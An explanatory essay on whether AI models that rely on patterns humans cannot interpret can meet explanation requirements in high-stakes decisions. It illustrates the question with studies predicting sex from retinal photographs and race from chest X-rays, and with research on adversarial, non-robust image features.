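# AI patterns that humans cannot understand, and the demand for explanations in high-stakes decisions

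## The argument, and what "explain" can mean

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program derives rules from examples. A bank might supply records of a few hundred thousand past loans, including which borrowers repaid, and get back a model, which is a mathematical formula that turns a new application into a score. Hospitals, courts, police forces and insurers also use such models, sometimes for high-stakes decisions, meaning those that can seriously affect a person's health, liberty, money or rights.

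People who make high-stakes decisions often have to give reasons for them. An explanation requirement is a legal, professional or ethical demand for the reasons behind a decision that an AI system made or shaped. Many of the best-performing models make this requirement hard to meet because they are black boxes, meaning that people can see their inputs and outputs but cannot follow how they get from one to the other. Explainable AI developed as a research field in response to this problem, as did an argument that some of the field's goals are unattainable.

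### The argument in four steps

1. A model with very many inputs and adjustable numbers finds patterns that predict outcomes.
2. Some of these patterns are ones that no human can recognise or interpret.
3. High-stakes decisions must come with an explanation.
4. So either the requirement fails for some high-stakes decisions, or the people making them must do without those patterns and lose accuracy.

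Different writers supply different steps of the argument. Leslie (2019) states the second in *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety*, a guide for the British public sector, when describing models that run on "high dimensional correlations that are beyond the interpretive capabilities of human scale reasoning". ("High dimensional" means involving very many inputs.) Patil and Heinrichs, a neuroscientist and an ethicist at the German research centre in Jülich, state the conclusion most plainly. In *Verifiability as a Complement to AI Explainability*, they expect AI to outgrow human comprehension, "so that especially high-performance systems cannot fulfil the requirement of explainability". They also find it ironic that people now ask machines to explain themselves, when the rule-based "expert systems" of the 1980s ran into trouble partly because human experts could not put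 their own knowledge into words.

In an essay for the OECD, H.M. Cartwright of Oxford University cites a slogan version of the argument, George Dyson's "third law" that a system simple enough to understand will be too simple to behave intelligently, and one complex enough to behave intelligently will be too complex to understand. Suzuki (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, states a related theorem that a complex environment, good performance, an interpretable explanation and complete faithfulness cannot all occur together.

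Those who accept the argument still have to choose between the two sides of step 4, and some would relax the requirement. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025), in *Managing explanations*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, hold that complexity can make it "impossible to connect the model output back to understandable rules, patterns or inputs". They suggest that financial regulators could grant waivers to complex models that clearly and significantly outperform simpler ones, provided that the gap in explainability is limited and the bank adds safeguards such as frequent stability tests, human oversight and automatic cut-offs. Emmert-Streib, Yli-Harja and Dehmer (2020), in *Are AI models explainable in a way that humans can understand them?*, go further. They write that an AI system may need no explanation if its error rate stays below an acceptable level, and that politicians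 who could not explain a nuclear reactor have overseen them for decades. The philosopher Alex John London has argued for putting accuracy first in medicine.

Others would keep the requirement and accept simpler models, even if a model people can follow predicts less accurately than the best black box. How much accuracy is lost, if any, is disputed. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026) treats the trade-off between accuracy and explainability as a central theme of the field, while *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) calls it "widely assumed" and attributes it to the habit of treating explanation and prediction as separate goals. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin denies that there is any general trade-off. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) adds that building an equally accurate readable model can take a lot of specialist work.

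The conclusion follows from premises 2 and 3 only with two further assumptions. The first is that a model restricted to patterns humans can understand predicts less accurately. The second is that "explain" in premise 3 means giving people an understanding of the pattern itself, which premise 2 rules out. Whether "explain" means this depends on who wants the explanation and why.

### How a model learns, and what it is not told

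A model starts with its adjustable numbers, called parameters, set more or less at random. Developers run an example through it, compare the output with the known answer, and compute a "loss", a number that grows as the output gets worse. An algorithm then changes each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. After this has been repeated over enough examples, the outputs become good. A single colour photograph of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels supplies three million input numbers, and GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 175 billion parameters.

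In the basic version the loss measures error and nothing else. Developers often add a penalty to keep parameters small, but that has no bearing on whether people have a word for the pattern. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, made the point with mathematics. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input x into a number, scaled to have an average of zero and a variance of one. The correct label y is +1 or −1, say dog or cat. A feature is "ρ-useful" if

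E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, with ρ > 0,

which means that, averaged over all the data, the feature agrees with the label by at least the amount ρ. Suppose half the pictures show dogs, and a feature outputs +1 or −1 and matches the label 80% of the time for dogs and cats alike. Its usefulness is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. That figure is the same whether the feature picks out floppy ears or a faint ripple across the pixels, and training has no reason to prefer the ears.

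Dario Amodei writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that such systems are "grown more than they are built", a phrase he takes from Chris Olah, a fellow founder of the AI company Anthropic. Developers choose the conditions of growth and then have to investigate the result.

### Three ways a pattern can defeat people

Sometimes people cannot perceive the pattern. Ilyas and colleagues showed this by altering training pictures. They might take a photograph of a dog, change the pixels too slightly for a person to notice until an ordinary model classified it as a cat, and then label it "cat". They did this across whole collections, choosing each new label at random. To a person, the resulting pictures look mislabelled. Yet a new model trained only on them correctly classified 63.3% of normal test images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, where guessing would score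 10%. On a simplified version of the larger ImageNet collection, the score was 87.9%. Models with ordinary training scored 95.3% and 96.6%, respectively.

A follow-up by Gabriel Goh found that a small amount of the accuracy could have come from faint visible traces of the new class that had leaked into the altered pictures. But Ilyas and colleagues also ran a version in which every picture of one class got the same wrong label, so that anything visible pointed to the wrong answer, and the models still reached 43.7% and 64.4% accuracy. That is fairly strong evidence of a useful signal that people miss. It is less clear why they miss it. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests that people either have weaker eyesight or can't take in features spread across a whole image. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some of these signals are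 entangled with patterns people do recognise. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes these signals from blind spots in a particular model, which can also fool it without involving any useful pattern.

In other cases people can see all the data but have no concept for the regularity in it. For example, anyone can read the letters of a DNA sequence. AI systems have become much better at predicting such sequences, but Amodei notes that the patterns behind the predictions are often hard for people to understand and give no biological insight, though recent research has begun to decode some of them. Whether someone has the concept they need depends on the person and the time. Emmert-Streib and colleagues imagine a theory of cancer as mathematical as modern physics, which a few specialists could interpret but practising doctors would find opaque. Kästner and Crook, in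 *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, likewise define a system's opacity as relative to a person's aims and existing knowledge.

Or the pattern may have too many parts to hold in mind. Suppose a credit model has 30 familiar inputs, such as income, rent and missed payments. If the effect of each input can depend on one other, there are 435 pairs to consider. If it can depend on two others, there are 4,060 triples. Any single pair or triple might make sense to a loan officer, but Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite research suggesting that people can follow only about seven rules or nodes at once.

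People may be unable to understand a real model for all these reasons at once, but each reason needs a different remedy. Magnifying a faint signal helps an observer who couldn't see it, but not one who lacks the concept needed to understand it. Someone faced with 4,060 triples needs a good summary, which will leave out some of the detail.

### Readable models and explanations added afterwards

An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow how it reaches its output. For example, a lender using a list of rules might refuse anyone with three missed payments in the past year, then refuse anyone whose debts exceed their annual income, and approve the rest. A reader can see what the rules are, even if they are bad rules.

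For a black box, the usual recourse is a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the output. One family of these methods, feature attribution, scores each input for its share in the output. An insurer using the method SHAP might tell a driver that the premium reflects driving history (40%), type of vehicle (30%) and location (20%). For pictures, the scores are usually shown as a heat map, which colours the regions that counted most. A counterfactual explanation instead states what difference in the inputs would have changed the decision. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that it refused a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have granted it at £45,000.

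Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches what the model does. Suppose someone sums up a black-box model in one short rule that gives the same answer as the model for 90 out of 100 applicants. For the other ten, the rule gives a reason for a decision the model never made. Even for the 90, the model may have reached its answer in a different way. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026), in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, accept that such explanations only approximate a model's workings but argue that they can still be useful.

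Validation means testing a model's outputs against what actually happened, regardless of how the model reaches them. A common measure is AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a model gives scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 to three patients who have a disease, and 0.5 and 0.2 to two healthy patients. The sick patient has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of one sick and one healthy patient (the exception is 0.4 against 0.5), so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Halving every score would leave the AUC unchanged, since it depends only on the order. A high AUC therefore does not mean that a score of 0.6 is a 60% chance of disease, and it doesn't reveal which patterns the model used.

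### What people want an explanation for

Hatherley and colleagues reject what they call the "silver bullet" thesis, the idea that the black box problem is a single problem with a single solution. If they are right, we have to ask separately for each purpose whether explanation is attainable, because each purpose calls for a different kind of explanation.

Developers and doctors looking for errors check for shortcuts, which are patterns that predict well in the training data for reasons unrelated to the task. For example, most photographs of cancers might come from one clinic's camera. Cartwright distinguishes asking an AI system why it reached a conclusion from asking why it got something wrong, and observes that scientists rarely ask the second question, partly because someone must first notice the mistake. A useful answer to that question covers the model's behaviour in general. The image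 model CLIP labelled an apple as a phone when somebody stuck a note reading "phone" on it. A heat map could have highlighted the note, but Kästner and Crook observe that this would not explain why the model relied on the note and ignored the fruit. Researchers could explain it once they found units inside CLIP that responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name.

Someone refused a loan wants grounds to contest the decision or a way to get a different one. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) argues that people cannot appeal effectively without adequately understanding the reasons for a decision. The explanation must be true and specific to the applicant, but it need not describe the whole model. An applicant can learn what to change from the £45,000 counterfactual, but someone whose file contains another person's debts needs to know which data the bank used.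 Mortgage law can forbid lenders to use a model unless they can give such reasons.

Consent requires a different kind of explanation. A patient deciding whether to act on an AI system's recommendation needs to know what the system is for, how often it is wrong for people in a similar condition, and what the alternatives are. Validation provides much of this information. Some ethicists take the more demanding view that the patient should also be told the reasons behind the recommendation.

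Assigning responsibility requires a record of who picked the training data, who tested the model, who approved it, and who could have overruled it. Leslie warns of an accountability gap when that work is spread over so many people that no one is clearly responsible for the harm. The obstacle is often commercial. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite, half of the responding financial firms only partly understood the AI they used because they relied on models from outside suppliers.

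Scientists want the pattern itself, in terms they can test and build on. Cartwright worries that AI systems could find valuable new laws but be unable to explain them, and that a field could slowly fill with laws no one understands. Even when people can read a pattern, they may not know what causes it. Children who spend the most time at school have poorer eyesight on average, and an AI system could easily find that correlation. A scientist would still want to know whether studying damages the eyes or whether short-sighted children spend more time in school.

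## Sex from retinal photographs: a hidden pattern partly decoded

Ophthalmologists (eye doctors) photograph the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, to look for disease. In the photograph, blood vessels branch from a pale patch called the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The macula, to one side of the disc, is used for detailed vision and has a small pit, the fovea, at its centre. Ophthalmologists had examined retinas since the mid-1800s without learning to tell a man's from a woman's.

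*Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2017) showed that a neural network, a model made of many layers of simple calculations, could predict a patient's sex from retinal photographs. The group, mostly at Google, trained the network on photographs from 284,335 patients. It predicted sex with an AUC of 0.97 both on 12,026 new patients from UK Biobank, a British health study, and on 999 from EyePACS, an American screening service for diabetic eye disease. The UK Biobank patients were mostly white and free of diabetes, and the EyePACS patients were mostly Hispanic and diabetic, so the result doesn't depend on a quirk of one population. But the training photographs came from the same two sources, so the study didn't show how well the network would do elsewhere.

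AUC and accuracy are different measures, although some later papers treat an AUC of 0.97 as 97% accuracy. Japan's National Institute of Informatics trained its own network on 131,031 photographs and got almost the same AUC, 0.971, but the network identified the sex correctly in 92.0% of cases.

In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) used a Google tool that needs no programming to train a network on UK Biobank photographs. The network was right for 86.5% of the photographs they had held back from training (AUC 0.93). On 252 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, accuracy fell to 78.6%. Most of the fall came from diseased eyes. The network was right for 85.4% of the 144 photographs without disease around the fovea, almost matching its UK Biobank result, but for only 69.4% of the 108 with it. Korot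 and colleagues infer that the network relied partly on the fovea, though patients with disease there may well have damage elsewhere in the retina too.

Clinics already know their patients' sex and make no decisions based on this prediction, so the only explanation anyone wants is a scientific account of the pattern itself. The task is a good test of whether people can find one, because the correct answer is known for every photograph and experts start with no knowledge of the pattern.

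### Looking for the signal

Poplin and colleagues made heat maps using separate, smaller networks that predicted less well than the one that scored 0.97. Three ophthalmologists looked at 100 maps for each trait without knowing which trait it was. For sex, they agreed that the map highlighted the optic disc in 78% of cases, the blood vessels in 71% and "nonspecific features" in 50%. The reliability of such maps is disputed, and even a reliable map only shows people where to look. A man's optic disc might be larger, paler, rounder or sharper at the edge than a woman's, and the heat map could look the same in each case.

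*Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues, 2020), a letter replying to a paper of the same name, lists ophthalmologists' guesses, which ranged from the thickness of the optic nerve to traces of mascara. The team trained their own network, which identified sex correctly 82.9% of the time, and used it to check some of these ideas. One was that the network detects a patchwork in women's retinas, which might form because women usually have two X chromosomes and each cell switches one off at random. Women with Turner syndrome have only one X chromosome, so they can't have the patchwork. The network still classified 33 of 36 photographs from people with the syndrome as female, and the team dropped the idea.

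Next they moved a grey square across each photograph and recorded when the network's output changed. Covering the area around the disc changed the output in about 80% of 120 photographs, and covering the centre of the macula did so in about half. The team then drew boxes around the disc and the fovea in 15,000 photographs. The sizes and positions of the boxes hardly differed between the sexes, but the angle between certain blood vessels did. An online quiz taught people to use this angle and other visible signs, but the 210 people who finished it averaged only 54% on the test photographs, where guessing would score 50%.

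### From fourteen hypotheses to five

Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues at the University of British Columbia were more systematic in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023). They used explanation methods only to generate hypotheses, which they then tested on new photographs.

They took a network that could already recognise everyday objects and retrained it on photographs of healthy eyes, using about 70% of a collection of 4,746 and keeping the rest for tuning and testing. Poplin and colleagues had used about 1.8 million images. With so much less data, the new network reached AUCs of only 0.66 and 0.73 on its two test sets. A copy trained on randomly shuffled labels did no better than chance, so the network trained on the correct labels, though weak, had learned a real pattern.

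The team then studied two kinds of picture. The first were heat maps, which highlighted the disc, the vessels and to some extent the fovea in both men and women. The second were photographs that an algorithm altered step by step to make the network's output more strongly "male" or "female". The "male" versions gained thick tubes like blood vessels and a sharper disc, while the disc faded in the "female" versions. From these pictures the team guessed that the vessels and disc are more prominent in men. They turned the guess into 14 statements they could check by measurement, for example that the ring around the disc is darker in men.

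They tested all 14 on 100 new photographs, and nine passed. They then tested those nine on another 400, this time correcting for the higher chance of a fluke when running many tests, and five passed. The table gives each effect size, which is the difference between the male and female averages divided by the typical spread within each sex.

| Measurement | First test (100 photographs) | Second test (400 photographs) | Passed both |
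|---|---|---|---|
| Number of vessel branches | 1.07 | 0.27 | Yes |
| Number of vessel junctions | 0.98 | 0.30 | Yes |
| Total vessel length | 0.79 | 0.21 | Yes |
| Area of optic disc | 0.71 | 0.12 | No |
| Vessel cover, upper quarter nearest the temple | 0.61 | 0.19 | Yes |
| Vessel cover, whole photograph | 0.59 | 0.01 | No |
| Size of vessel-free zone at the fovea | 0.55 | 0.02 | No |
| Vessel cover, lower quarter nearest the temple | 0.51 | 0.05 | No |
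| Darkness of the ring around the disc | 0.35 | 0.24 | Yes |

Every effect was smaller in the larger sample. With photographs of 50 male and 50 female eyes, an effect had to reach about 0.33 to pass the first round, and the five that also passed the second round were all below that in the larger sample. Chance had probably exaggerated them enough to pass the first round, which may have excluded other real differences of a similar size. The first-round count is also wrong, because ten of the 14 differences, not nine, were statistically significant at the usual threshold. One of the ten, vessel cover in the macula, is missing from the second round. For both reasons, the list of five is probably too short.

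Both rounds of testing compared men's retinas with women's. Neither checked whether the network relied on the five differences it had helped people find, so we don't know how accurately they describe how the network works. That hardly matters to a scientist studying how male and female eyes differ, but it would matter a great deal to someone who had to explain the network's output for one particular patient.

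### Fifteen minutes of teaching

Delavari and colleagues then tried to teach people the differences. They recruited 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs. Each participant looked at 100 pairs of photographs, one of a man's eye and one of a woman's, and picked the man's. The ophthalmologists got 51.6% right and the lay people 52.0%, and neither score was distinguishable from guessing. Everyone then spent about 15 minutes watching a short presentation on the differences and practising on 50 pairs, seeing the right answer after each one. On a second 100-pair test, without feedback, the ophthalmologists scored 65.9% and the lay people 66.2%.

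Years of looking at retinas gave no advantage either before or after the lesson. The team compare this with an older study of people who sort day-old chicks by sex, a job thought to need long experience. Once researchers identified a simple distinguishing feature and explained it, beginners quickly performed as well as professionals. Finding such a feature may be harder than learning to use it. People could see at least some of the retinal pattern all along, and lacked only a description of what to look for.

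Both groups had done better during practice, when the ophthalmologists scored 74% and the lay people 80%. Some of the learning may have faded once the feedback stopped, or the practice pairs may have been easier.

Because the trained people chose between two photographs, their scores can be compared directly with a network's AUC, which is the share of random man-and-woman pairs that the network would get right. They got 65.9% of pairs right, which is in effect an AUC of 0.66. (The 54% in the online quiz was for single photographs and corresponds to an AUC of roughly 0.56.) The trained people roughly matched the network behind their lesson, which had scored 0.66 and 0.73. A network with an AUC of 0.97 would get about 3 pairs in 100 wrong, while the trained people got 34 wrong.

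The match is consistent with people having learned everything they could from the network, as Delavari and colleagues suggest, but people and the network could also have reached the same score by getting different photographs right. In the online quiz, Dieck and colleagues found no significant correlation between people's confidence and the network's on correctly classified photographs, which suggests that the two relied on different cues. And since the Vancouver network was weak, the experiment doesn't show how much people could learn from a strong one.

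### How much is missing

A rough calculation gives a sense of the gap. Suppose a measurement follows a bell curve with the same spread in both sexes, and call its effect size d. Then

AUC = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The largest effect to survive both tests, 0.30, gives an AUC of 0.58. Reaching 0.97 takes an effect of about 2.7. Unrelated measurements combine as d = √(d₁² + d₂² + …), so it would take about 80 separate differences of 0.30 to get there. The five confirmed ones would reach only about 0.65 even if they were unrelated, and they aren't, since a retina with more vessel branches will usually have more junctions too. The rest of the pattern could be a crowd of small differences like these, or a few large ones that nobody has named.

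Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues prompted the letter with their 2020 paper, *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*. They measured features that ophthalmologists already had names for, such as the colour around the disc, the shape of the disc and the angles of the vessels, rather than examining the network. In 112 young adults, a formula using seven of these measurements predicted sex with an AUC of 0.78, according to the results section. The abstract mislabels this as an accuracy of 77.9%, and later papers have repeated the mistake.

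The formula is an interpretable model that multiplies each measurement by a fixed weight and adds up the results. When the average measurements for men and for women are put in, colour accounts for more than four-fifths of the difference between the two totals. Men's retinas look redder around the disc, which Yamashita and colleagues attribute to the choroid, the layer behind the retina, being thinner in men, so that its large blood vessels show through more clearly.

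Another study by the same group suggests that the signal comes from many weak differences combined. In *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* (2023), Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues followed 109 Japanese schoolchildren and took 54 measurements from each photograph. The AUC for predicting sex was 0.56 at an average age of eight and a half, 0.46 a year later, and 0.73 at eleven and a half. Even at the oldest age, only five of the 54 measurements differed significantly between boys and girls, and the values overlapped on those too, so most of the predictive power must have come from combining measurements. The rise around puberty suggests that sex hormones are a cause, but the sample is small and the dip below chance shows that the figures are noisy.

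If the sex difference is spread across dozens of retinal measurements, as the crowd theory holds, no doctor could weigh them all up by eye. A scientist could still write them down, check each one and look for its cause, but the resulting explanation might not help a doctor examining a patient.

Hand measurement is still well short of the best networks. *Relationship between fundus sex index obtained using color fundus parameters* (Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues, 2024) used 42 measurements from 1,653 people aged 40 or over on the Japanese island of Kumejima and reached an AUC of 0.80. Colour can't fully explain the networks' accuracy either, since a network trained by Dieck and colleagues was right 82.9% of the time on photographs with much of the colour evened out. They concluded that the remaining features are "unknown or even unconceivable to us". The evidence supports "unknown", but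 nobody has shown that the features are inconceivable.

Better tools for finding candidates already exist. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues, 2023) describes an image generator that changes one visual attribute of a photograph at a time, which was used to pick out the attributes that most affected a network's output. A panel of doctors, engineers and social scientists then proposed what each attribute was and why it might help the prediction. The method, designed for networks that predict well, shows people what matters in an image as well as where it is. It suggested sex differences in the retina that were new to the literature, but these are still hypotheses and need the kind of measurement that reduced 14 ideas to five.

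The generator also revealed that a network may have used make-up as a shortcut. In photographs of the outside of the eye, make-up was associated with the network's prediction of low haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. Mascara had also been suggested, whimsically, as an explanation for the retinal predictions.

### Trying to use the pattern

The Kumejima work turned the formula's output into a "fundus sex index", which runs from 0 for the most masculine retina to 1 for the most feminine. (The fundus is the back of the eye.) Within each sex, people with more masculine retinas tended to have slightly longer eyes, but they were no taller. In *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2026) looked for links between the index and disease. Women with high blood pressure averaged 0.68 on the index,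 against 0.63 for other women, and women with diabetes averaged 0.74 against 0.64. But only 27 women had diabetes, and when the team analysed all the factors together, only sex was still significantly related to the index, so a doctor could do little with these results.

In *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025), Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues asked whether diabetes damages men's and women's retinas differently. They collected 2,967 photographs of eyes with diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina's blood vessels, and matched the men and women for age, ethnicity, severity and long-term blood sugar. Two networks predicted sex with AUCs of 0.72 and 0.75. The heat maps mostly highlighted the macula in women, and the optic disc and outlying vessels in men. The team suggest that women may therefore be at greater risk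 of macular oedema, a swelling that threatens central vision, and men at greater risk of proliferative retinopathy, in which abnormal new vessels grow and can cause blindness.

If that were true, it could change how doctors screen and treat patients. For now it is an untested idea from a heat map, as the team's earlier 14 hypotheses were before anyone measured anything. The collection contained no healthy eyes for comparison. An earlier study of sex prediction, which the team cited in 2023, had found that the disc supplied most of the evidence for "male" and the macula for "female", so the split may have little to do with diabetes. Researchers could test the idea without a neural network by following men and women with equally severe retinopathy and counting how many develop each complication.

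## Race from X-rays: a pattern spread through the whole image

Researchers could name a few of the differences between men's and women's retinas by measuring them, but they have had less success explaining a pattern in X-rays. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to predict from medical images whether patients had described themselves as Asian, Black or White. Radiologists, the doctors who interpret such images, generally believed this was impossible.

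The chest X-rays came from about 209,000 patients in three American collections. A network trained on any one collection could also identify race in the other two, and the AUC was between 0.91 and 0.99 for every racial group. The AUC for telling Black from White patients was about 0.9 on X-rays of the hand and neck, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans, and 0.81 on mammograms.

Developers, hospitals and regulators want an explanation of the pattern so they can tell whether race affects the output of models built to diagnose disease. Gichoya and colleagues treat race as a social category and point out that genes vary more within races than between them, so the pattern might come from anatomy or from how hospitals treat and X-ray different groups.

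### The explanations that failed

To test the obvious explanations, Gichoya and colleagues either tried to predict race from the suspected factor alone or removed that factor from the images. A high AUC in the first kind of test, or a fall towards 0.5 in the second, would have supported the explanation.

| Suspected factor | Test | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Body-mass index | Index alone | 0.52–0.55 |
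| Breast density | Density alone | 0.54 |
| Breast density and age | Both, without the image | 0.61 |
| Disease | Diagnostic labels alone | 0.52–0.61 |
| Brightness of tissues | Averages alone | 0.50 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build | All together, without the image | 0.64–0.65 |
| Disease | Network on X-rays with no disease finding | 0.91–0.95 |
| Bone density | Network on X-rays with the brightest areas clipped | 0.94–0.96 |

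None of the explanations came close to accounting for the networks' performance. Predictions from all the recorded factors combined scored only 0.65, while networks given the images scored above 0.95. The networks also did about as well as usual among patients of similar weight.

Some of the tests are weaker than others. Nobody checked whether clipping the bright areas had removed all the bone. A network trained on X-rays in which disease was equally common in every group predicted race with an AUC of only 0.75. Balancing a collection usually means discarding images, so the smaller training set may explain the low score, but disease could also matter more than the other tests suggest. An earlier study by Jabbour and colleagues got an AUC of just 0.66 on X-rays from 1,296 patients. Gichoya and colleagues suspect this was because the study adjusted only the final layers of a network already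 trained on other collections.

### Filters, crops and masks

The team then filtered the images to find out where the signal was. A low-pass filter keeps broad shapes and removes fine detail, and a high-pass filter does the reverse. Networks trained on low-pass images did well until the images were very blurred. Networks trained on high-pass images still did well when the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the images were X-rays.

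Shrinking the images didn't remove the signal either. *Reading Race* (2021), the preprint of the study, lists twelve sizes, from 512 by 512 pixels down to 4 by 4. The AUC stayed above 0.95 down to 160 by 160 and then fell, but it was still better than chance at 4 by 4, which is sixteen grey squares. Adding noise to full-size images lowered the AUC to between 0.74 and 0.80.

The signal had no clear location. Networks did better on X-rays with the lungs removed than on the lungs alone, and best on the whole image. When the team covered the areas that heat maps had highlighted, the AUC fell but never below 0.67. The team also divided X-rays into a grid of nine squares. Removing any one square made little difference, and in most cases a network given a single square did almost as well as one given the whole image. Heat maps don't help much with a pattern like this, because an accurate one would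 have to highlight nearly the whole image.

Tests of this kind can locate a signal when it is concentrated in one part of the image. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* describes networks that could tell Black from White participants in heart MRI scans. The networks relied mainly on areas outside the heart, and when the researchers cropped the scans tightly around the heart, accuracy fell almost to chance. *Not Color Blind* (2021) found that a network could predict race even from black-and-white maps of the retina's blood vessels, although pigment would be the obvious signal in a retinal image.

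### A thousand weak clues

A made-up example shows how a pattern can be made entirely of simple parts and still defeat a short explanation. Suppose two groups of people differ in 1,000 measurable features, such as the width of a particular rib. The features are unrelated to one another, and on each one the group averages differ by only 0.1 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical spread within a group). By the formula used for the retinal measurements, combining n of them gives

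AUC = Φ(d√n/√2), with d = 0.1.

| Features used | AUC |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 0.76 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 |

On average, about 520 of a person's features lean towards their own group and 480 towards the other. A model that adds up all 1,000 is almost always right. An explanation listing any ten of them would be true and easy to read, but those ten alone predict a person's group little better than guessing. Theorems on short explanations generalize this problem.

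If the X-ray signal came from 1,000 independent features spread evenly over the nine squares of the grid, each square would hold about 111 of them, and a network given one square would reach an AUC of only 0.77. The real networks did almost as well with one square as with nine, so much of the same information must be repeated across the image. That is encouraging for anyone looking for a cause, because some possible causes, such as the settings of the X-ray machine, affect the whole image at once. But a difference in overall brightness can't be the full answer, since a high-pass filter removes it.

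### Hidden patterns in ordinary photographs

Researchers have to work out what a network is using in X-rays. Ilyas and colleagues could control what a network used, because they built training sets of relabelled photographs in which only imperceptible changes matched the labels.

They call the patterns in those changes "non-robust". A feature f is robust if it stays useful even after the most damaging small change δ to the picture:

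E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, with γ > 0.

The faint ripple in the earlier example had a usefulness of 0.6, but if someone can always reverse it without visibly changing the picture, its worst-case usefulness is −1. The ripple is then useful but not robust. Floppy ears are harder to reverse without anyone noticing.

Ilyas and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, training an ordinary network on images that kept, as far as possible, only the features used by a network trained to withstand small changes. The resulting network was much harder to fool but, as *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* notes, also less accurate on natural images. This is direct evidence that restricting a network to these features lowers its accuracy, at least on everyday photographs. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as a model relies on non-robust features, no explanation of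 it can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. A better explanation method wouldn't help, so developers would have to change how they train the model.

The patterns seem to belong to the data rather than to any one network. Ilyas and colleagues trained five types of network on the relabelled pictures. The types that learned most from these pictures were also the easiest to fool with changes designed for a different network, as one would expect if different networks tend to learn the same patterns.

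*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* later confirmed the basic result and narrowed what it means. It also flipped, cropped, rotated or recoloured pictures that had been altered to fool a network. Ordinary altered pictures kept their false label 95% of the time. Pictures designed to fool one network but no others went back to the correct label 86% of the time, which suggests that they exploited weaknesses in that network.

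Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tried other ways of training, such as having a network fill in missing parts of a picture. On CIFAR-10, networks trained on the hidden patterns kept as little as 31% of the accuracy they would have had with the original pictures, while networks trained on the robust patterns kept at least 79%. Li and colleagues conclude that the hidden patterns are more like shortcuts tied to one training method. The patterns still predict the labels of new photographs, but people may learn little about dogs and cats from them.

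Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, offer a rival explanation of why small changes fool networks. They trace the problem to "superposition", in which a network stores more features than it can keep separate. Activating one feature then partly activates others, and an attacker can exploit the overlap. They found about twice as much overlap in ordinary networks as in robust ones. The two explanations may be compatible, since *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) argues that training against attacks makes a network drop its non-robust features, which leaves fewer to store and so reduces the overlap.

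Some hidden patterns may be accidents of how people collected the pictures. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* puts these in a separate category. Patterns in X-rays could also be accidents of how hospitals take the images.

### How hospitals take the images

*The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) reports that a 2024 study by William Lotter found that technical settings contribute heavily to race prediction. One such setting is the view, the direction in which the beam passes through the body. For most chest X-rays, the patient stands and the beam passes from back to front. When patients are too ill to stand, staff often use a portable machine and the beam passes from front to back. If hospitals use the two views in different proportions for different racial groups, a network can learn something about race from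 the view. Gichoya and colleagues had presumed that two of their collections avoided this problem, because each hospital used the same locations and procedures for everyone.

Grey levels also carry some of the signal. A brightness histogram records how many pixels have each shade of grey but not where they are, so it contains no anatomy. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) investigated whether these histograms reveal race in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, and Sutariya and Petersen cite the paper as showing that they can.

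Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RadDiff*, had an AI system compare large sets of X-rays and describe the differences in words. They first trained a network that predicted race with about 75% accuracy across three groups. They then compared the X-rays it confidently classified as White with those it confidently classified as Asian. The "White" set had more medical devices, such as implanted ports for giving drugs. Seven of the ten leading descriptions of the "Asian" set were about how normal the images looked. Shen and colleagues conclude that differences in care and imaging, rather than biology, largely drive race prediction.

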